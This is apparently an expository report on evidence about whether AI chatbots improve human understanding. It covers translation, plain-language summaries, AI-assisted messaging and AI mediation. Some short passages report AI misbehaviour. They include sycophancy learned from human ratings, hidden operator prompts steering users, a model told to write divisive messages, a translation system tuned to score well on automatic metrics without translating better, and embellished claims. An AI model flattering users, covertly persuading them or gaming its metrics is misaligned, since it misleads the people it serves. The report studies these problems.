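# Whether AI improves human understanding: evidence on mediation, persuasion, sycophancy and misinformation

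## The claim that AI helps people understand one another, and how it can be tested

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Most people use them by talking to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A chatbot can translate a letter, put a medical report into plain language, set out the other side of a political argument or answer a factual question. Some observers expect these abilities to bring people's understanding and beliefs closer together, while others expect chatbots to reduce the knowledge that people share.

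### The optimistic claim

The boldest version of this claim comes from industry. In *Better Human-to-Human Communication with AI Agents*, Weborg, a founder of the software company OneReach.ai, asks readers to imagine "conversations with no misunderstandings, language barriers, or confusing jargon" and promises that AI will deliver them. Weborg has in mind tools that rephrase unclear questions, condense long messages, translate live speech and put experts' terms into everyday language. The article closes with a remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about a "universal translator", but Huang was talking about converting one kind of data into another, a much narrower task than translating between people.

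Public officials make a more modest claim and can cite examples. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, local leaders used AI tools to gather the views of nearly 8,000 participants on what their community should look like in 25 years. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, credited AI with making it possible to "understand the opinions, concerns, and interests of thousands of people" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

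A third group of optimists focuses on what the public believes about the facts. In "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (3 March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the crowd and that LLMs "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to the summary in Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, LLMs can do this because they can apply encyclopaedic knowledge to one person's odd question, answer doubts patiently, and pass on expert opinion without the condescension that makes people resist it. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* traces the word "technocratising" to Williams's essay.

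In *Pro-social media*, Matthews reaches a similar view through history. The printing press and social media gave people access to more and more conflicting accounts of the world. American network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at the dinner hour showed one of three newscasts. Matthews groups LLMs with television because developers train them on much the same text and they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies context. Even Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built, fits this pattern. When users of Musk's platform X asked it about a video of a fatal shooting by an immigration agent, its answers displeased many of the conservatives in the thread.

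John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026) tested this idea using tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and political beliefs. It found that every major chatbot nudged conversations away from the extremes and towards expert positions. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. The pattern held when the chatbots had information about the user's politics, and they almost never endorsed conspiracy claims about rigged elections or vaccines and autism. This is the optimists' best evidence for convergence, though a nudge within a conversation may not change anyone's mind for long, and moderate positions are sometimes wrong.

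In its strongest form, the claim is that anyone can now consult an AI that is patient, multilingual and mostly well-informed, and that millions of these conversations will help people understand each other and the facts more clearly. Its proponents also have doubts. Williams grants that experts are often wrong and that society might lose some of its variety of views. Matthews worries most about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or good advice warrant, because a flattering chatbot gives each user a different picture of reality.

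### The pessimistic claim

The most developed opposing argument is an economic model from February 2026, presented in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. The model includes two kinds of knowledge: general knowledge and knowledge of one's own case. In an example from the MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), someone deciding how to invest needs to know both how stocks differ from bonds and how much risk they can bear. People usually acquire both kinds at once, which adds to the general knowledge that everyone else uses.

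When an AI system supplies good personal advice, each person in the model has less reason to study, so fewer people add to general knowledge. If people cut their effort sharply in response and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge in the modelled economy eventually vanishes, even though everyone still receives good advice. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off past a certain point. The MIT Stone Center draws a drastic policy conclusion from this: a temporary moratorium on such AI, then a permanent cap on its accuracy.

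The result is a theorem about a model, so how well it applies to the real world depends on how much people actually stop learning when advice is easy to get. In the same model, better pooling of what people have learned for themselves always raises welfare, so a tool that helps people share knowledge would count in AI's favour.

A second pessimistic argument is that the convergence Matthews welcomes could lead everyone to miss the same important things. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) warns that LLMs tend to produce output near the centre of the range of views in their training text, so relying on them heavily could narrow what a society knows. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove within another model that replacing many specialised sources with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. Matthews partly concedes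 the point with an example from the television era. In 1961 the head of CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of civil rights activists.

An older fear concerns fakes. In 2024 the journalist Charlie Warzel wrote of a "post-truth universe" in which people struggle to believe anything they did not see for themselves. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* quotes the phrase and describes first expecting AI to deepen the problem, then coming to suspect the opposite.

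Others doubt the effect will be large in either direction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a political science preprint from May 2026, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people follow little political news and seldom raise politics with chatbots, and because public opinion is hard to change for long.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

These writers are often talking about different things. Weborg means messages, Gorman means residents' concerns, and Williams means beliefs about the world. Yang Min makes a related distinction in *Can Artificial Intelligence facilitate communication within the UN context?*, a United Nations University commentary from December 2025. One tradition, after the mathematician Claude Shannon, treats communication as sending information from one place to another, while another, after the philosopher John Dewey, treats it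 as making meaning together. Yang answers the title's question "Yes and No". AI already helps UN staff transcribe, translate and sort text, but the technical experts Yang consulted judged it too weak on tone and cultural nuance to build consensus. The commentary relies on literature and interviews and does not test the claim itself.

A dispute between two neighbours shows why the distinction matters. Ruth's garage wall has cracked, and she blames the roots of Omar's lime tree. Omar writes that he will "look at the tree in spring". Ruth understands his words if she sees that he is offering to inspect the tree, not agreeing to fell it. She understands his reasons if she can explain, in terms he would accept, that he wants to keep the tree because he planted it with his late wife. He understands hers if he can explain, in terms she would accept, that she fears the wall will fall on her children.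 Once both can do this, they have mutual understanding, though they may still disagree about the tree.

Suppose a leaking drain cracked the wall. Ruth and Omar could have a warm conversation, agree that the tree's roots were to blame, cut down the tree and both be wrong. Or a surveyor could convince them both that the drain was the cause, without either learning why the other cared so much. If Ruth feels 95% sure of judgments like this one but is right only about 60% of the time, she is also badly calibrated, and is likely to ask for the tree to be cut down before she calls a surveyor.

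| Outcome | What it means | How a researcher can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding words | Grasping what someone said | Ask the reader to paraphrase the message or answer questions about it |
| Understanding reasons | Grasping why someone holds a view | Ask each side to state the other's reasons, and let the other side judge the result |
| Belief accuracy | Holding beliefs that match the best available evidence | Compare answers with that evidence |
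| Calibration | Being as confident as one is often right | Collect the answers people gave with 80% confidence and count how many were correct |

### How a chatbot produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, calls LLMs "remarkably good generative statistical models of human language". If Ruth types a question about roots and walls, the model draws on patterns from many texts about roots and walls, but it has no access to her wall. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the model's input, and recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before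 they answer. Both can make answers more accurate, but both still rely on the same token-by-token process.

After this first stage of training, a model only continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. They train it on examples of good answers, and they often have people rate its answers and adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Because people tend to like being told they are right, ratings can also train a model to agree with them.

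The last layer is the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot's operator gives the model before the user's first message. The user usually does not see them. A mediation service might instruct its chatbot to set out both neighbours' concerns fairly, while a tree-felling firm could instruct the same model to recommend felling, and Ruth might not notice the difference.

### How an experiment measures a change in belief

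Researchers assign people at random because asking them whether a chatbot changed their minds is unreliable, and so is comparing users with non-users, who differ in many other ways. Suppose a thousand residents of a town rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they believe that its tap water is unsafe. Researchers randomly assign 500 of them to discuss the evidence with a chatbot and the other 500, the control group, to chat with it about their hobbies. Everyone then rates their belief again.

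Both groups start at an average of 60. Afterwards the first group stands at 48 and the control group at 57. The first group fell by 12 percentage points, the unit for a difference between two positions on such a scale. But the control group fell by 3 without hearing any evidence, perhaps because people answer more cautiously the second time. The effect of the conversation is the difference between the two changes:

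(48 − 60) − (57 − 60) = −9 percentage points.

Another team might have used a seven-point scale, on which a 9-point shift is impossible. To compare the two studies, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the ratings, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If the SD in the first study is 30 points, the 9-point effect is 9/30, or 0.3 SD. A shift of 0.45 points on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 would be equally large.

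Chance alone could produce some gap between the groups. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 500 people, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is then roughly 6.5 to 11.5 points. With 20 people per group, the interval would be about five times as wide and would include zero. Careful teams also preregister their studies, filing their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data, and ask participants again weeks later because many effects fade.

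The 9 points measure persuasion, which is a change in attitude, belief or action that a message or conversation causes, whether its content is true or false. The same change makes beliefs more accurate if the water is safe but is harmful if it is unsafe. The 9 points also do not measure whether anyone now understands why their neighbours distrust the water company.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

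OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 1 billion in August 2026. Rocha's *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026) reported that on 29 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 1.2 billion people a week. The number of individuals may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, according to which users were counted by account or, if they had not logged in, by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

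Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on memory. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. Forty-nine percent used chatbots, and 24% did so daily. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of all adults; 20% sought medical advice, 13% got news and 10% looked for emotional support or advice. Sixty percent read the AI summaries above search results, so AI-written answers also reach many people who don't use chatbots. Twenty-eight percent of adults thought chatbots made them better informed, and 5% thought chatbots made them less informed. This measures how informed people feel, which may have little to do with how accurate their beliefs are.

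News is still a minor use of chatbots. The Reuters Institute's yearly survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% between 2025 and 2026, while only 1% called AI their main source. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports no rise in the UK or the US. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) suggests that people want help understanding the news as much as they want headlines. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 33% ask whether a source is reliable, and 30% have stories made easier to understand. Forty-four percent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

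OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages by purpose, defining "asking" as seeking information or clarification and "doing" as having ChatGPT produce something. OpenAI reports that asking is the largest category outside work. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance made up about 29% of use in the 2025 study, and the share of information-seeking grew from 14% to 24%.

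### Why a single verdict is hard

Weborg's article discusses ending misunderstandings, but it also recommends an AI agent "in your ear" during difficult conversations, to supply facts that make the user "more persuasive" and hints about the other person's feelings that give the user an advantage. The article treats this as another way of communicating better, which is technically true. To explain Omar's attachment to the tree so that Ruth understands it, a chatbot has to find words that fit what she already believes and fears. A tree-felling firm that wants her money needs the same ability, as does a swindler who wants her to think the wall will collapse tomorrow.

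Good results from one use therefore do not carry over to another. According to an article on ArcaMax, the chatbots found to weaken belief in conspiracy theories were "deliberately designed to challenge users' views with evidence", while a company that trains its chatbot to hold people's attention may have good reason to build one that does the opposite.

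## Translation, plain-language summaries and help with wording

The most direct way for AI to remove a barrier to understanding is to restate one person's words so that another can follow them. People use chatbots to translate between languages, to put specialist writing into plain language, and to reword their own emails before sending them. Researchers have studied translation far more thoroughly than the other two uses, but they have mostly asked experts to grade the text and seldom asked readers what they understood.

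### How an LLM translates

An LLM translates the same way it answers questions, by generating one token at a time, starting from the source text and an instruction such as "translate this into Polish". It can take in a whole document, so it can use an earlier paragraph to determine whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river.

Developers can improve a general model with further training on translation. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere did this. After a first stage of training, the model already translated more than 90% of the training documents without major errors, so the team kept only the documents the model got wrong. The model drafted a translation, a second model marked the errors and a third repaired them, for up to ten rounds. The team then trained the first model to produce translations more like the repaired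 versions and less like its own drafts.

In a later step, another LLM judged translations and rewarded good ones. Average quality barely changed, and a few languages with little training text got worse because the judge was weak in them. The team needed another round of training to correct this. People who checked early versions also found that the model handled idioms and formality poorly. In languages such as Korean and Polish, the wrong form of address can make a friendly request sound rude.

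### How researchers score a translation

The main public test is a yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, annotators who knew both languages marked every error as minor or major and then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, professional translators also sorted errors into categories, and a formula turned the errors into a score.

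These scores measure how good a translation seems to a bilingual judge. They don't measure comprehension, because nobody asks a person who needs the translation what it means. Judges also disagree more in some languages than in others. When annotators scored the same passages, their scores correlated almost perfectly for Egyptian Arabic (0.96) but only weakly for Chinese (0.23) and Maasai (0.17).

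Automatic scores are cheaper than human evaluation, but they can mislead. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, yet human annotators usually preferred other systems. Its developers had trained it using similar scores, so it may have learned to score well without translating better. LLM judges improve on older formulas, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that for some tasks they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But agreement varies widely by language pair and subject, and it is sometimes low both between LLMs and people and among people themselves.

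### Widely spoken and poorly resourced languages

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at WMT25, finishing in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs and matching or beating the human translators in 10 of those. The humans were professionals, but their work had not gone through the extra checks that are usual for court documents or published books. The scores below come from the human evaluation by Kocmi and colleagues. They are comparable within a row but not between rows, because each language had its own annotators.

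| From English into | Best AI system | Human translator |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The choice of system matters more in smaller languages. In Icelandic, Claude 4 scored 47.8, some 30 points behind Gemini, while in Ukrainian the gap between them was under five. Systems also produced the wrong language, giving Maasai speakers Swahili and using Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, where the task called for Egyptian Arabic. The organisers call the Maasai translations "largely unusable". But a human translator scored below 10 out of 100, and the annotators hardly agreed with each other, which suggests that something was also wrong with the test.

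Speech was the hardest material overall. The organisers took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube and supplied automatic transcripts, so transcription errors could carry over into the translations. The best system for Estonian scored 96.8 on a story and 71.0 on speech, and the best for Italian scored 87.0 and 71.9. A live conversation leaves less time to correct errors than recorded clips do.

Models have improved since. In *Hy-MT3*, a report from the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored between 93 and 96 out of 100 when translating between English and 64 poorly resourced languages, within 1.5 points of their scores on 33 better-resourced ones. If these scores are right, the clear gap seen in 2025 has nearly closed for these 64 languages.

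There is reason to be careful with these results because both judges were LLMs. One, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the models being judged, and its translations ranked first. When the same team used a different LLM as judge, Claude ranked above DeepSeek. A judge that is weak in a small language, as Cohere's was, may also miss problems that a native speaker would notice.

A model can also have a high average score and still make many errors. Tencent's own new model averaged 91.3 on 5,000 samples of real-world text, yet the judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8% of its outputs, down from 56.0% for its predecessor. Most of the errors were not disastrous, as only 2.2% of its translations scored below 60. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 92.5 on the same samples, so it probably makes a fair number of such errors too.

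### When a fluent translation is wrong

An example in *Hy-MT3* shows why readers miss these errors. A Chinese sports post said that a person named Xia Yuyu had moved the whole country. The surname Xia is also the word for "summer", and the character in the given name means "rain". Tencent's older model translated this as "The summer rains touched the hearts of countless Chinese people", which no longer mentions a person. Because the English is smooth, a reader who doesn't know Chinese would have no reason to suspect a mistake, while a clumsy translation would at least give them a reason to be careful.

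In a hospital, the same kind of error can injure someone. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translated 100 sets of instructions containing 647 sentences. They judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones accurate, but 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese could have caused significant harm. Each set averaged six or seven sentences, so if the harmful errors were scattered at random, about four in ten Chinese sets would contain at least one.

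Those rates are for Google Translate before LLMs became the main translation tools, and they are surely lower now. Quality still varied between languages after chatbots arrived. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster et al., 2024) found both tools close to professional translators in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese but worse in Haitian Creole. Both hospital studies relied on expert ratings, so neither shows how many patients would have misunderstood their instructions.

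Asylum cases are especially vulnerable to translation errors because they depend on small details. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman who told US officials in interviews that she had gone through a particular event alone. Her written statement seemed to mention other people, and a judge rejected her claim over the discrepancy. A human translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". One case gives no error rate, but it shows that mistranslating a single word can have serious consequences.

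A UN officer quoted by United Nations University expressed a similar worry about AI in the organisation's communication: "We cannot allow AI to mislead this process". AI can also get specialist vocabulary wrong. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* describes a competition on English–Turkish scientific texts in which models remained well behind human experts at following the experts' own terminology, though the best baseline was GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

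### Do plain-language summaries help readers?

People can struggle to understand specialist writing even in their own language. Researchers working on this problem have more often tested readers directly. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either an original text or a version simplified by an LLM, then answer multiple-choice questions about it. Those who read the simplified version got 3.9 percentage points more answers right. The gain was largest for biomedical papers, where one would expect readers to struggle most, at 14.6 points, compared with 3.5 points for legal texts.

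A harder test is to compare AI-assisted summaries with those that people have already written for the public. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes a plain-language summary with each review. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three of these or three that ChatGPT had helped to write. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), participants answered ten questions per summary about what the review asked, the benefits and harms it found, and how certain the evidence was.

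The AI-assisted group averaged 88.9% and the other group 89.0%. The trial tested whether AI-assisted summaries were at most 10 points worse, and the confidence interval, from about 2 points worse to 2 points better, was well within that limit. Trust ratings were also similar, at 3.98 and 3.91 out of 5.

But the AI-assisted summaries also took a lot of human work. Experts refined each one in up to three rounds, and a representative of patients and the public then checked it for clarity. The team corrected numerical errors before any participant saw the text. Volunteers had to rate their own English reading at 7 out of 10 or higher, which excluded many of the people who most need plain language. Both groups scored near the maximum, so a difference between the summaries would have been hard to detect. The trial therefore supports AI as a drafting tool for Cochrane's writers, but it provides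 little evidence about someone who pastes a medical paper into a chatbot at home.

It also shows why readability formulas are a poor substitute for testing readers. The AI-assisted summaries scored clearly better than the human ones on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which is based on word and sentence length (63 versus 50), but readers understood both equally well.

Studies of unedited summaries have mostly collected opinions or counted errors. In *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker had editors and laypeople blindly rate 18 summaries by ChatGPT-4o and 18 by people. The raters gave ChatGPT's summaries two more points out of ten for readability and one more for information. They would have submitted ChatGPT's summaries in 64% of cases and the human ones in 36%. These ratings measure satisfaction,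 and people can be satisfied with a summary that is wrong. In 2023, *The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries* checked ten summaries by Claude 2 against the underlying reviews and found major errors in the results of three, all of which gave the wrong total number of participants.

### Simpler text, broader claims

Summaries can overgeneralize a study's findings, an error that is harder to spot than a wrong number. Suppose a trial finds that patients over 60 who took a pill slept 20 minutes longer. "The pill improves sleep" is shorter and easier to read, but it also covers younger people, whom the trial didn't test, and leaves out how small the benefit was. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for this error. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized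 in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in model-written summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same research.

When researchers told models to avoid inaccuracies, the models were about twice as likely to overgeneralize as when they were simply asked for a summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. The models in that study are now several generations old, though, so their error rates may not apply to current systems.

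A related fault persisted into 2026, at least in a small translation model. When Tencent's older model translated an English advertisement for a creatine supplement "designed to support strength" into Chinese, it added that the creatine had outstanding efficacy and combined "perfectly" with magnesium. Its successor kept to the original claims. One advertisement proves little about science summaries, but it suggests that developers can reduce such embellishment when they look for it. Across the 5,000 samples in *Hy-MT3*, the share of translations with omissions or additions fell from 21.2% to 5.5%.

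Overgeneralization is also a problem for comprehension tests. A reader can correctly answer every question about a summary that says "the pill improves sleep" and still come away with a false belief about the pill. A good test has to take its questions from the original research, including some about whom the result applies to and how sure the researchers were.

### Suggested replies and rewritten messages

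When an AI tool helps with a personal message, the reader still forms an impression of the sender as well as learning about the subject. Early experiments used "smart replies", the short suggested answers that appear under a message. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy question by text. In each pair, both partners, one or neither had smart replies. People used them for about one message in seven. Conversations went faster and the language became more positive. People also rated partners who used the suggestions as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

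However, the more people thought that their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative they found that partner. Both results can be true because people are bad at guessing whether AI was used. In the Cochrane trial by Devane and colleagues, for example, readers attributed 55.4% of the human-written summaries to AI with human help. A sender can therefore lose trust over a message they wrote without any assistance.

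The smart-reply study did not assign suspicion at random, so people may have suspected partners whom they already disliked. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by controlling what participants were told about who wrote a message. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. An AI system wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive. Within that group, people who suspected that the "human" had used AI felt less supported.

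*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that unlabelled replies by an AI system made people feel more heard than replies by other participants did. The system was also better at identifying the emotions of the people it replied to. If this shows any understanding of their reasons, that understanding is the software's. When a friend forwards such a reply as their own, the recipient feels heard by someone who may not have understood the problem.

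Cardon and Coman (2025), in *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, surveyed 1,100 professionals about messages from a manager. When AI had helped only a little, 83% considered the manager sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when it had helped more. People seem to accept light editing but object when the tool supplies the sentiment, since a congratulation is partly a sign that someone took the trouble to write it.

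These experiments measured warmth, cooperation, sincerity and the feeling of being heard, but not whether the recipient understood the message better. A chatbot can make a message warmer while obscuring what the sender means. Suppose that Omar writes to Ruth, "I won't cut down the tree, but I'll pay for someone to look at the wall", and asks a chatbot to make it friendlier. It returns, "I'd love to find a solution that works for both of us." Ruth would probably like the chatbot's version more, but she would not learn from it that Omar has refused to cut down the tree or that he has offered to pay for someone to look at the wall.

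## AI as a mediator between people who disagree

Good help with a disagreement makes each side easier to listen to while keeping its position clear, which the chatbot's rewrite of Omar's message did not do. Researchers have tested assistants that suggest gentler wording during an argument, systems that draft a statement for a whole group, and chatbots that argue the other side themselves. These tools can make people warmer towards opponents or bring a group closer to agreement, usually by modest amounts. Evidence on mutual understanding is much scarcer, because researchers have mostly asked people how they felt and seldom asked one side to state the other's reasons.

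### Gentler wording during an argument

For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not. Each pair argued by text. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it first, or send the original.

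If someone typed "Banning rifles won't stop criminals," an acknowledging version might be "I can see you care about keeping people safe, but I don't think banning rifles would stop criminals," which makes the same claim about rifles. People accepted two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. According to a text analysis, the accepted versions changed the tone of the messages but not their topics.

The benefit went mainly to the partner, who did not have the assistant. Partners who received at least one reworded message rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than the control group did, on measures such as feeling "heard and understood". They were also 2.5 points more willing to give opponents a respectful hearing, and about 6 points more willing if the conversation ran its full length, which it did for only 44% of participants. People who used the assistant didn't rate the conversation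 any better, but they became about as willing as their partners to hear opponents out.

Participants' views on gun policy changed no more than those of the control group, as the team wanted. The team found no lasting effect when it contacted participants again nearly three months later.

A writer can accept GPT-3's restatement of a partner's point without thinking about the point, and the survey did not measure whether partners could explain each other's reasons.

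A different operator could have such an assistant do the opposite. In one condition of the experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), researchers instructed GPT-4o to suggest messages that pressed the participant's own view firmly, "even if it is divisive". Debate can also become more polite while opinions move further apart. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) studies online debate after the launch of ChatGPT and suggests that LLMs contribute to this pattern by helping people write comments that affirm their side's views in cooperative language. Politics changed in many other ways over the same years, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern is due to ChatGPT.

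### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A more ambitious approach is to look for a text that a whole group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system to do this at Google DeepMind, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

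Five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An LLM trained on statements that earlier groups rated highly then drafts 16 candidate group statements. A second, smaller model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the 16. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winners, which the participants then rank themselves.

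Each participant then writes a private critique of the top statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft new statements, the group ranks them, and everyone chooses between the top original statement and the top revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The participants never talk to each other, so the machine works like a human mediator who visits each party in a separate room.

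The voting rule matters because many people may dislike the statement with the most first choices. Suppose statement A would lower the voting age for all elections, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18. Five people rank them as follows.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

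B has the fewest first choices but wins under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to compare statements two at a time. B beats A by 3 to 2 because the two people who want C prefer B to A, and it beats C by 3 to 2 because the two people who want A prefer B to C. A statement that beats every other one wins. If no statement does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of these chains of victories. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

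### How well it worked

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they had training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

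The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer whatever they have just worked on, so the team ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher than the ones that didn't.

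Opinions also converged. The team measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one would score 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups that read and rated each other's opinions without mediation.

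That comparison suggests that the group statement matters, and that exposure to other views isn't enough. It doesn't show that an AI has to write the statement. In an exploratory analysis, the team found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had won. The AI's advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

### What happens to minority views

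A statement that most of a group likes could simply be the majority's opinion in diplomatic language. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a model that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much each side had contributed to the statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques.

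AI mediation did not leave out minority views, at least on average, but people's own opinions still shifted towards the majority. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that an average doesn't protect any particular person. For instance, suppose the fifth person in the voting example changes their mind and ranks A first, B second and C third. A now beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so the Schulze method picks A, even though two of the five people rank it last.

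Chooi and colleagues propose giving groups a veto in proportion to their size. Suppose three people rank three statements A, B, C, from best to worst, and two people rank them C, B, A. The two are 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. They can block A because they prefer both B and C to it, which is 67% of the statements. The three are 60% of the group, so their threshold is only 40%. They can block C, but they can't block B, because they prefer only A to it, which is 33% of the statements. That leaves B, the only statement that nobody ranks last.

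In tests on preferences that ChatGPT simulated, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard. LLMs that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, unless they were poorly matched to the population. Real groups may behave differently, but building the veto into the Habermas Machine would only require changing the voting rule.

A fair rule also depends on accurate predictions of what each person wants. In the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the machine's designers warn that LLMs may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

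They also concede that statements could become short and bland if they had to satisfy a very large group. They propose starting with small groups and combining the results. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where an idea had dropped out. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, so we don't yet know whether this would work.

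### A chatbot as a civil opponent

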